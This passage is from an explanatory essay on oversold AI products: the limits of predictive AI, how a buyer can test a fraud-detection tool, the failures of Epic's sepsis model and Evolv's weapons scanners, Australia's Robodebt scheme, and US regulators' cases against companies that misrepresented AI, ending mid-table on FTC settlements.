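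In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton define snake oil as AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. They argue that it is most common in predictive AI, which forecasts what individuals will do so that an institution can decide how to treat them. Hiring scores and reoffending scores are examples. They consider generative AI, which produces text and images, flawed and oversold but useful. Because both are called "AI", they argue, people who are impressed by a chatbot may trust a hiring score that has nothing in common with it. They compare this to a world where "vehicle" is the only word for every form of transport.

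They make two main arguments against prediction. The first is that people's lives depend on accidents and on other people's choices, most of which aren't recorded in any database. Their best evidence is the family contest, where models using thousands of variables did little better than one using four. The second is that an accurate forecast can still lead to a bad decision. In their example, a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The forecast was right because doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive.

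The oldest reply came from Dawes, nearly fifty years before the book. A dean had objected that a formula with a correlation of 0.4 was hardly better than a committee with 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that explaining 16 per cent of the variation is better than explaining 4 per cent, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable by any method. Universities have to choose students and judges have to decide whom to release, however weak the predictions. In a study by Lin and colleagues, the half of one group of offenders that participants judged riskier contained 58 per cent of the people who later returned to prison, little better than the 50 per cent expected from chance. The half picked by a standard risk checklist contained 74 per cent, and that picked by a logistic regression 80 per cent.

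Comparing a forecast with human guesswork makes sense only if somebody has to guess. An agency could avoid guessing by helping every family, or by choosing among qualified applicants by lottery. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) proposes that courts use risk tools to diagnose which kinds of help would lower a person's risk. That requires evidence about cause and effect, which a good forecasting score does not provide.

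Pennsylvania's parole board began using machine-learning forecasts in 2013, and reoffending among parolees, especially violent reoffending, fell significantly afterwards, according to Chicago Booth's *Who Is Most Likely to Commit Another Crime?*. The board stopped using the tool in late 2019 after the state's corrections department raised concerns about racial bias. Richard Berk, the University of Pennsylvania researcher who built the tool and studied its effects, disputes the finding of bias. The drop in reoffending is encouraging, but a simple before-and-after comparison would not separate the effect of the forecasts from other changes in those years.

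Another reply is that researchers have been using the wrong data. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models, given essays written by British schoolchildren born in 1958, predicted their cognitive ability and later education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or teachers' assessments. Essays may contain information that a survey misses. But ability and education are steadier than eviction or job loss, and children born in 1958 attended schools quite unlike today's.

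The disagreement is partly about whether outcomes are unpredictable in principle or only with the data now available. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the same long-running study to find out why forecasts fail. Data that stop at age nine, for instance, cannot include a death in the family when the child is 12. Better models cannot supply that missing information, though they may make better use of early signs.

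Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about products marketed as identifying future star employees or criminals with high accuracy. The replies show that a modestly accurate forecast can be worth using if it beats how people would otherwise decide. The phone company's tool is predictive AI by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, but a mistaken forecast costs the company an unnecessary discount, and it can find out within three months whether the forecast was right.

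### How to check a claim

A buyer can test a product without deciding whether it is AI. Suppose a bank processes 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a vendor offers an "AI" tool that catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 495 genuine payments. Staff check every flagged payment, at $5 each, and each missed fraud costs $500. The bank's old hand-written rule catches 85 frauds and wrongly flags 500 genuine payments.

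| | Frauds caught | Genuine payments flagged | Accuracy | Share of flags that are correct | Cost of checks and missed frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing | 0 | 0 | 99% | – | $50,000 |
| The old rule | 85 | 500 | 95% | 15% | $10,425 |
| The "AI" tool | 90 | 495 | 95% | 15% | $7,925 |

A tool that flags nothing is right about all 9,900 genuine payments, so it is 99 per cent accurate but catches no fraud. The vendor's tool makes 505 mistakes and is 95 per cent accurate. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, but an investigator who checks them finds about one fraud in every seven payments, instead of one in every hundred. The tool saves money if each check costs less than about $77. Accuracy was also misleading in the reoffending data. COMPAS was 89 per cent accurate on violent crime, about what Lin and colleagues would have got by predicting that nobody would reoffend.

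A bank buying a fraud-detection tool should ask for a list of its inputs and when each becomes available. If one of them is whether the customer has disputed the payment, the tool will do very well on old records but fail on live payments, because customers dispute a payment only after it has gone through. A calibrated probability of fraud is more useful than a score of 8 out of 10, because it shows how likely fraud is and lets the bank compare the expected loss with the cost of a check.

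The vendor should be able to say whether people chose the tool's weights or a procedure fitted them to data and, if a procedure did, whose payments it used and when it last ran. Given Dawes's results, hand-picked weights are not a reason to reject a tool, but a tool that uses them will not adapt to a new kind of fraud until somebody edits it.

The vendor can truthfully advertise a saving of $42,075 compared with using no tool, but the saving over the old rule is $2,500, so the bank should pay no more than that for each 10,000 payments. The bank should also have an analyst fit a logistic regression and a boosted tree to the same records for comparison, which may take only a few days. Salganik and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to find out whether a complex model is more accurate in their own setting than a simple one or an expert, and whether the gain is worth what it takes to build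 and understand the model.

A tool usually performs worse as the data it is used on becomes less like the data used to build it. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, a diagnostic tool was 95.8 per cent accurate on the patients used to build it, 89.5 per cent on others held back from the same group, 83.1 per cent on later patients and 79.5 per cent at another hospital. A seller could quote any of these figures, so a buyer needs to know how the tool performs on new data from their own setting.

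Even if a tool has the same error rates at every bank, a smaller share of its flags will be correct where fraud is rarer. If a second bank has only 20 frauds in 10,000 payments, a tool that catches 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine payments will catch 18 frauds and wrongly flag 499 genuine payments. Only about 3 per cent of its flags will be correct, so staff will have to check about 29 flagged payments for each fraud they find.

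The medical review found an advantage for machine learning only in the comparisons at high risk of bias, and most of those researchers weren't selling anything. A vendor has more reason to choose a flattering test. The bank can run its own test in the same way as the family contest. It gives each vendor last year's payments with the frauds marked, but holds back the most recent three months. It then scores every entry, including the old rule and the analyst's regression, on those months by the same measure. The test needs plenty of frauds, because with only 100, the difference between catching 90 and catching 85 could easily be luck. If many vendors enter, the winner's score will also be slightly too high, since the best of several results is partly luck. Scoring the winner again on the following month's payments would give a fairer figure.

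## What goes wrong when a tool is oversold, and who answers for it?

A bank that buys a poor fraud detector loses mostly its own money and can run a better test next time. Patients, schoolchildren and people on benefits can't test the tools that hospitals, schools and governments use on them, so they depend on someone else to have checked that the tools work.

### The assumption that a product works

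*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI's critics, too, often fail to check whether a tool works. Arguments about a hiring tool, for example, tend to be about whether it is biased, whether anyone can explain its scores and whether applicants trust it, all of which take for granted that the tool can pick good employees. Audits of hiring tools rarely test whether the scores predict anything, and a program that chose applicants at random would probably pass the bias audit that New York City requires.

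Critics add to the problem when they exaggerate the power of the technology they attack, which the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". Raji and colleagues give the example of researchers who accept companies' claims that their recommendation software can steer purchases and votes, when the evidence suggests it has little such power. Asking first whether a product works also simplifies the argument, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

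Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, which journalists helped to compile. They kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology that somebody described as AI, machine learning or data-driven had done harm by failing. They sorted the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal; engineering mistakes; breakdowns after release; and false or exaggerated claims. The cases illustrate how products fail, but they can't be used to estimate what share of products fail because the database includes only incidents and controversies.

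American law already prohibits misleading claims, even if the seller did not intend to deceive, and lets buyers sue for breach of warranty. But warranty damages are limited roughly to the price of the product, which is little help to a patient or tenant injured by the product. That person would need to sue under product liability law, but as of 2022 no such case over defective software had led to a verdict.

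The argument has since reached mainstream policy documents. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces the four groups in its discussion of general-purpose AI. It warns that confusion about what a system can do leads people to rely on it too much, and that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk. It also notes that some faults appear only in real use, as happened with a widely used hospital program.

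### Epic's sepsis warning

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of US hospitals use, released a program to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis.

The program was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum like the phone company's, with a penalty on large weights. Epic fitted it to pooled records from three healthcare organisations. It used data such as a patient's age, test results and medication to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which it updated every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, where 0.5 is random guessing.

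Epic mostly described its sepsis program accurately. Its marketing called the program a "predictive model" (Epic, 2019), and *Reducing Sepsis Mortality by 18% Using Machine Learning* used "machine learning", a fair term for a fitted regression. Epic did put "Artificial Intelligence" in a headline about another program, which identifies patients whose condition is getting worse, in *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020). That program was probably its Deterioration Index, which is also a regression, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. The label "artificial intelligence software" for the sepsis tool came from the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a press release about the tool's failings.

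The claimed results deserve more suspicion than the name. The 2019 marketing credited the model with helping Lee Health, a Florida hospital group, cut deaths from sepsis by 20 per cent since 2015. If Epic released the model in 2018, it can't have contributed to the decline for most of that period.

#### The independent check

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of a commercial program for predicting sepsis, conducted by University of Michigan researchers on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the program missed 1,709 of these, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent, but sepsis occurred in only 843 of those, or 12 per cent, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one case. The program caught 33 per cent of the cases,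 while flagging 18 per cent of stays at random would have caught about 18 per cent.

The model's AUC was 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) reported that it was "only correct 63% of the time", but AUC doesn't measure accuracy. The model was right about roughly 80 per cent of the stays, fewer than if it had never raised an alert.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure came mainly from different definitions. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program could therefore get credit for predicting what a doctor already suspected. It also used antibiotics as an input, so its predictions could draw on that suspicion directly. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's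 analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Which scores count | AUC | Share of sepsis cases the program caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
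| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. An alert after that order gave them little new information. Some of the fall to 0.47 may instead have happened because cutting off the record at the first test leaves the program less data.

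The Michigan hospital's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or hospital stays and got an AUC of 0.65.

#### Who paid, and what changed

Hospital staff were the most visibly affected. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The validation studies did not measure whether patients died because staff trusted a low score or ignored a correct alert. Epic appears to have faced no penalty.

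A week after the 2021 study came out, Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) replied that such models "require analysis and tuning" and that Epic gave every customer a tool for checking performance locally. The advice is sound, but it leaves customers to find out whether the product works. Healthcare Innovation, citing the magazine Wired, reported that Epic had told customers the model was highly accurate although nobody independent had tested it.

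A weak predictor can still help if it prompts a good team to look again. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ended a trial of the alerts early because its new routine for responding to them worked well enough to use for every emergency patient. Epic credited "people, process and technology working in concert" in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The trial is better evidence than a fall in deaths at one hospital, though it tested the routine and the program together.

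According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, before the critical study appeared, and adopted the international definition of sepsis. The new version, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, and hospitals can refit it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with Epic's own figures, while the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version.

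The improvement may not be due to the trees, because the definition and the local refitting changed at the same time. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers had to leave out up to 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at one site. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the original.

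### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners for schools, hospitals and stadiums. It said its mission was to replace metal detectors with AI weapons scanners. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Evolv claimed that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors. Schools made up half its business, and more than 800 of them had its scanners.

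In its complaint, the FTC disputed the comparison with metal detectors. It called the difference "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Evolv replied, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, that the agency had challenged its past marketing but not its use of AI. Both can be right, since software may learn to tell a gun from a set of keys while relying only on signals from metal. Evolv is therefore a case of exaggerated AI, not of ordinary software relabelled as AI.

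In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife past a school's Evolv scanners and stabbed another student with it. The school then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent. If that means half of all pupils, a school of 1,000 would search 500 bags every morning. Sepsis alerts involve the same trade-off, since a lower threshold catches more cases but also flags more people who don't have sepsis. Evolv introduced a new setting in 2023 but told customers that it would still miss some knives, and advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. Those measures made the scanners more like the cheaper metal detectors they were supposed to improve on.

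The 2022 stabbing seems to be one in Utica, New York, where the district cancelled its contract. NBC Chicago also found stabbings in Buffalo, New York, and in Columbus, Ohio, two months after the Columbus district signed a $3 million contract. Metal detectors miss weapons too, and nobody seems to have compared the two technologies in similar schools, so it isn't clear how many of these attacks the cheaper metal detectors would have prevented.

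#### The settlement

The FTC announced a settlement with Evolv on 26 November 2024, and the BBC reported that the company did not admit wrongdoing. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) entered the court record on 5 December. It bars Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners can do, including with AI, and it let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

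All five commissioners voted for the settlement, but Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak disagreed about the right to cancel. The law the FTC used allows only injunctions against present or future violations. Ferguson thought that enforcing a contract won by deception could count as a continuing violation. Holyoak objected that the order rewrote existing contracts and that an injunction can't do this. The dispute matters to any school that buys an oversold product, because without a right to cancel, the school would still have to pay for it after the seller was banned from making more false claims.

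Evolv said that 92 per cent of the school customers eligible to cancel their contracts kept them, *Evolv retains 92% of education clients post-FTC resolution* (2025) reports. They may have been satisfied, or they may have had no replacement ready within the 60 days they had to decide. Baltimore's schools had signed a four-year deal worth $5.46 million while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology.

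Investors did better than schools. In April 2026 Evolv agreed to pay shareholders $15 million over claims that it had misled them about its product, testing, contracts and accounts. That was about 9 per cent of the most they might have won, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). Kessler Topaz's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action* reports that the court gave preliminary approval three days after the filing and scheduled a final hearing. Neither settlement was meant to compensate the students who were stabbed.

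### Robodebt

The largest harm of the three came from arithmetic. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. The main version was officially called the Online Compliance Intervention. Ministers expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party.

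Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The scheme took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose Dan earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when he claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. Dan reports no earnings while he is out of work and correctly receives the full A$500. His yearly income is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight when averaged. On that figure he should have received only A$50, so the program produces a debt of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. He owes nothing. (Dan and the benefit rates are imaginary.)

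Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off benefits usually don't have. The scheme left recipients to disprove their debts, often by finding payslips from years before. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to a summary published by the financial regulator APRA (2024). Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission thought that automation made matters worse. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights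 automation risk* quotes its finding that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did", and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes its remark that the coded rules were "extremely rigid".

People who received false debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme paid first. Taxpayers then funded a 2020 class action settlement, the cancellation of every debt based on income averaging, and a further A$475 million in compensation that the government agreed to in September 2025. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also counted the cost of running the scheme and holding inquiries into it, and said the projected savings were not real. Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when the cabinet approved the scheme, apologised as prime minister in June 2020.

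Nobody needed to call Robodebt AI to get it approved, but some people applied the label afterwards. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, Dana Mckay, a computing lecturer, used it as an example of low-income people facing "AI systems working against them". The label is technically doubtful, since averaging is simple arithmetic. Dan's debt would have been just as false if a neural network had calculated it, but a rule that covered only AI would have missed the scheme.

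### How a label can move the blame

Calling a program AI, or leaving a decision to a computer, can make people's choices look like the machine's. In 2011 the state of Idaho built a formula to limit the support it paid for people with developmental disabilities. The state's data were so poor that its staff threw out two thirds of the records. When people whose support had suddenly dropped asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret, until a court ordered it to reveal the details. Raji and colleagues report that the officials who heard appeals felt that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise". They also argue that governments use AI as a "smokescreen" for unpopular policies, citing Indiana, where the governor stuck with a $1.4 billion contract to automate welfare even though the number of refused applications rose by 54 per cent.

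These officials deferred to a computer or used one to avoid blame, but the word "AI" may have played no part in that. Idaho's reviewers would probably also have deferred to something called a "statistical formula".

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. A company can therefore benefit from saying that the computer decided. However, the studies compared computers with people, so they did not test whether calling software "AI" deflects more blame than calling it a "formula".

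Blame can also fall on whoever is nearest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture", but the only person who faced criminal charges was the operator in the driving seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

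Over-reliance on computers is well documented. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent. Some of that gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave. The study also doesn't show how much the AI label adds, because no group was told that the same suggestions came from a simple formula.

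#### "Just a tool"

A modest description can keep a program out of review. According to slides from the Food and Drug Administration, a 2016 US law removed some software that supports doctors' decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside the definition does not have to meet the agency's requirements before or after sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

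Sepsis alerts are a borderline case for regulation as medical devices. The training organisation CITI Program lists them among the examples that the FDA clearly treats as devices, because they are urgent. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reads the January 2026 guidance the same way and explains that the FDA takes this position because clinicians tend to over-rely on software when time is short. National Law Review considers this less certain, because the FDA removed most of its language saying that time-critical software automatically counts as a device and may have left the rest in by mistake.

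The exemption gives vendors a reason to stress that their software merely "supports" a doctor. New York City's hiring law gives employers a similar incentive. Proving that a particular vendor chose its words to escape review would take internal documents, and the existing evidence is mostly about incentives. Robodebt shows that simple software can avoid scrutiny without any careful wording. In the report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner found it startling how many ways the scheme had failed the public, beyond its "patently unreliable methodology".

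Buyers may soon have less information about the AI tools they are sold. Since the start of 2025, US rules have required health-software vendors to supply a "model card" for AI tools, listing facts such as the data used to train them. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from the government's health-technology office, would drop the requirement. The office's reason, quoted in Healthcare Dive, is that there is no public evidence the cards have led to the removal of "deficient or untested algorithms". That is true, but the requirement had been in force for less than a year. A careful hospital would have seen a problem with Epic's first model if a card had listed antibiotics among its inputs.

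### Costs to everyone else

Misdirected spending is the best documented of the wider harms, at least for individual buyers. Raji and colleagues describe how MD Anderson, a Texas cancer centre, cancelled a project using IBM's Watson after spending $62 million without results. They also describe ScaleFactor, a start-up that said its AI could replace small firms' accountants while dozens of human accountants did most of the work. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again. Nobody has added up such losses across a market, and a total would be hard to calculate because it depends on what each buyer would otherwise have bought.

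The claim that overselling makes people distrust good products is mostly assertion. A critical-care doctor writing in AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* says that journalists and health workers now assume sepsis tools won't work, and that vendors make lofty promises without supporting data, but the article offers no measurements. If anything, the two American cases suggest too little distrust. Most of Evolv's school customers stayed, more than 100 organisations kept Epic's weaker model, and the publicity about that model did not stop hospitals from adopting its better replacement. Those figures would not include hospitals that stayed away, so some distrust could have gone unnoticed.

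It is harder still to tell whether overselling distracts people from real risks. Raji and colleagues worried that talk of superhuman AI drew attention away from broken products, and in 2022 they called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature". Someone who takes that fear seriously could complain that stories about fake AI encourage people to dismiss real AI. Neither side has measured how attention moves. The 2024 international report covers both faulty products and loss of control in its chapter on malfunctions, but a regulator with a handful of technical staff might have to choose between them. Records of how such agencies divide their time would be a better test than counting headlines.

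## What have regulators and courts punished?

American law has no general rule about when a company may call its software AI, so regulators have used older laws against deception. They have mostly chosen cases they could prove without defining AI, because the software did not exist, people were secretly doing the work, or the seller had no evidence for the results it promised.

### When a claim breaks the law

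Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is unlawful if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decision. Sellers also need evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so a company can break the law by promising a result it has never tested.

The SEC protects investors, and its cases depend on a false or misleading statement about something "material", meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. The SEC only has to prove negligence in some cases against investment advisers and against companies that raise money with misleading statements. Investors who sue usually have to show that managers knew a claim was false or were reckless about whether it was true, unless the claim appeared in the documents for a public share offering. Criminal prosecutors have to prove intent.

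Judges also excuse "puffery", which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A factual claim differs from puffery because someone could show it to be false. Suppose a vendor sells the phone company the manager's fixed rule for flagging new customers who pay late. The vendor's brochure could contain all four of these sentences.

| Sentence in the brochure | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
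| "The smartest way to keep your customers" | Puffery |
| "AI-powered churn prediction" | Arguable, since it depends on what buyers take "AI" to mean |
| "Learns from your customers' behaviour" | A factual claim, and false |
| "Spots 90 per cent of the customers who will leave" | A factual claim that needs evidence |

Relabelling consists of the second sentence without the third or fourth. Nearly all the enforcement so far has concerned claims like the last two.

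### Two investment advisers

The SEC (2024) announced its first AI-washing cases, against the investment firms Delphia and Global Predictions, on 18 March 2024. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Delphia falsely told clients that it fed their personal data, including banking and social media information, into algorithms that picked shares. According to *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024), the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the orders, Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in July 2021 that it had never done this, and corrected its official brochure the next month. But it kept telling new clients by email that their data was helping to train its algorithm, and similar claims continued until August 2023. Delphia paid $225,000.

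Delphia may still have used AI. *SEC's AI washing charges 'a marketing stunt'* (Brownell, 2024) reported that its chief executive, Andrew Peek, wrote to customers that some "marketing sentences" about client data had been mistaken, but that the firm was "absolutely running state-of-the-art machine learning models" to forecast companies' results. Peek had an obvious interest in playing down the charges, though he added that he was not denying them. His account is compatible with the detailed findings, because the false statements that Mayer Brown quotes are about client data. If he was right, Delphia used AI, but not with client data in the way it advertised.

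The Global Predictions case comes closer to relabelling. The company called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". According to Mayer Brown, its platform used algorithms to recommend how clients should divide their money, and a chatbot passed on the recommendations but did not generate them. Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters* described the algorithms as "conventional".

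Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First-Ever Enforcement Actions for "AI Washing"* (2024) points out that in both cases the SEC avoided deciding whether the technology would have counted as AI. In the Global Predictions case, the agency relied on the company's inability to support its claims.

The $175,000 penalty also covered other false statements, so it is unclear what the AI claims alone would have cost the firm. It advertised a tax service it did not offer and claimed more than $6 billion in assets on its platform, while reporting to the SEC that it managed none. Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update March 2024* (2024) adds that the firm claimed to have beaten the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34 per cent without explaining what the figure measured.

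An adviser may not tell clients that an AI model makes its recommendations if no AI model does. Davis Polk thought this central issue "could not be simpler", but it is simple only when everyone agrees on what an AI model is.

### People presented as AI

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how Presto Voice, the company's system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, worked. Until September 2022 every unit in commercial use ran on another company's technology, though Presto called it "our technology". Presto then launched its own version, in which speech recognition turned customers' words into text and human agents, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, agents still entered about 70 per cent of orders.

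Presto claimed in five filings that its product eliminated human order taking. It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95 per cent, but counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. Even by that measure, the average at restaurants using Presto's own technology was 85 per cent when the company published it in December 2023. At a restaurant with the original version, staff would have stepped in for about 15 of every 100 orders, while off-site agents entered all 100.

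Presto's executives knew the wording was a problem. In January 2023 one of them objected that the company was quoting 95 per cent accuracy to investors when the AI was "doing NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, since the speech recognition was real and was AI by almost any definition. The SEC therefore had no need to dispute the label. It objected to Presto's claims about what the AI could do without people, and to the impression that Presto owned the technology.

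The SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again but did not fine it, after considering the company's poor finances and its cooperation. Presto had raised about $65 million from private investors in 2022 and 2023. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares before the order.

#### The Nate prosecution

Nate's shopping app promised to buy an item from any website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against him in April 2025. Its press release, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that the actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the screen showing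 the rate and told employees to keep it secret. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) adds that, according to the government, he told investors the app succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time and prioritised orders that investors placed themselves.

Part of the indictment comes close to the subject of relabelling. In autumn 2021, as the Christmas rush approached, Saniger allegedly told engineers to build "bots", programs that follow fixed steps on a web page. He had assured an investor that Nate was "not a bot, or a combo of bots", and had dismissed competitors' products as "dumb bots". Prosecutors therefore treat scripted software as different from the AI he had promised, and they don't need a textbook definition because he drew the distinction himself. They could also win without the bot allegations, since the call centre is enough to make the original claim false.

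Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the court set a status conference for 5 November 2026. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, says this is the first prosecution over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement. Settlements leave the limits of the law unclear because the defendants don't argue their side in court.

#### Fraud at AI companies

Some cases that lawyers list under AI washing have little to do with how software works. The recruitment start-up Joonko said it used AI to find candidates from under-represented groups. The SEC (2024) charged its founder, Ilit Raz, with inventing customers, revenue and candidates and with forging bank statements, but did not allege that people were secretly doing the AI's work. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, called the alleged conduct "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". The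 SEC put investors' losses at $21 million or more, and prosecutors put the amount raised at $27 million (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*).

Kubient, an advertising company, told investors that its AI program had prevented about 300 per cent more advertising fraud than rival products, although the program had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The law firm Quinn Emanuel compares AI cases like this one with older ones such as Nikola, the lorry maker that paid $125 million after its founder promoted a video of a prototype that was rolling down a slope. Regulators can bring such cases over misleading claims about a product without having to define AI.

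Other frauds used AI mainly to attract investors. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports an SEC suit over a crypto platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors with AI trading signals that never existed. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) puts the losses from fake AI share-trading schemes at more than $15 million. A jury convicted a businessman of running a $24 million Ponzi scheme around a promised "AI supercomputer", according to Tom's Hardware's *Crypto bro faces 280 years in prison for defrauding investors*.

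### What the FTC has pursued

The FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases, on 25 September 2024. Three were against businesses that sold online shops and claimed that AI would help the shops earn large incomes. The agency said customers of one, Ascend, had lost at least $25 million. The fourth case was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and the fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

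DoNotPay and several companies the FTC pursued in the following months sold working software and made specific promises about it. All four companies below settled.

| Company | Promise | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | An AI service that could stand in for a human lawyer | The company never tested whether it performed as well as one | $193,000 |
| IntelliVision | Facial recognition trained on millions of faces and free of racial and gender bias | The training images showed about 100,000 people, and the company lacked evidence on bias | Order, no payment |
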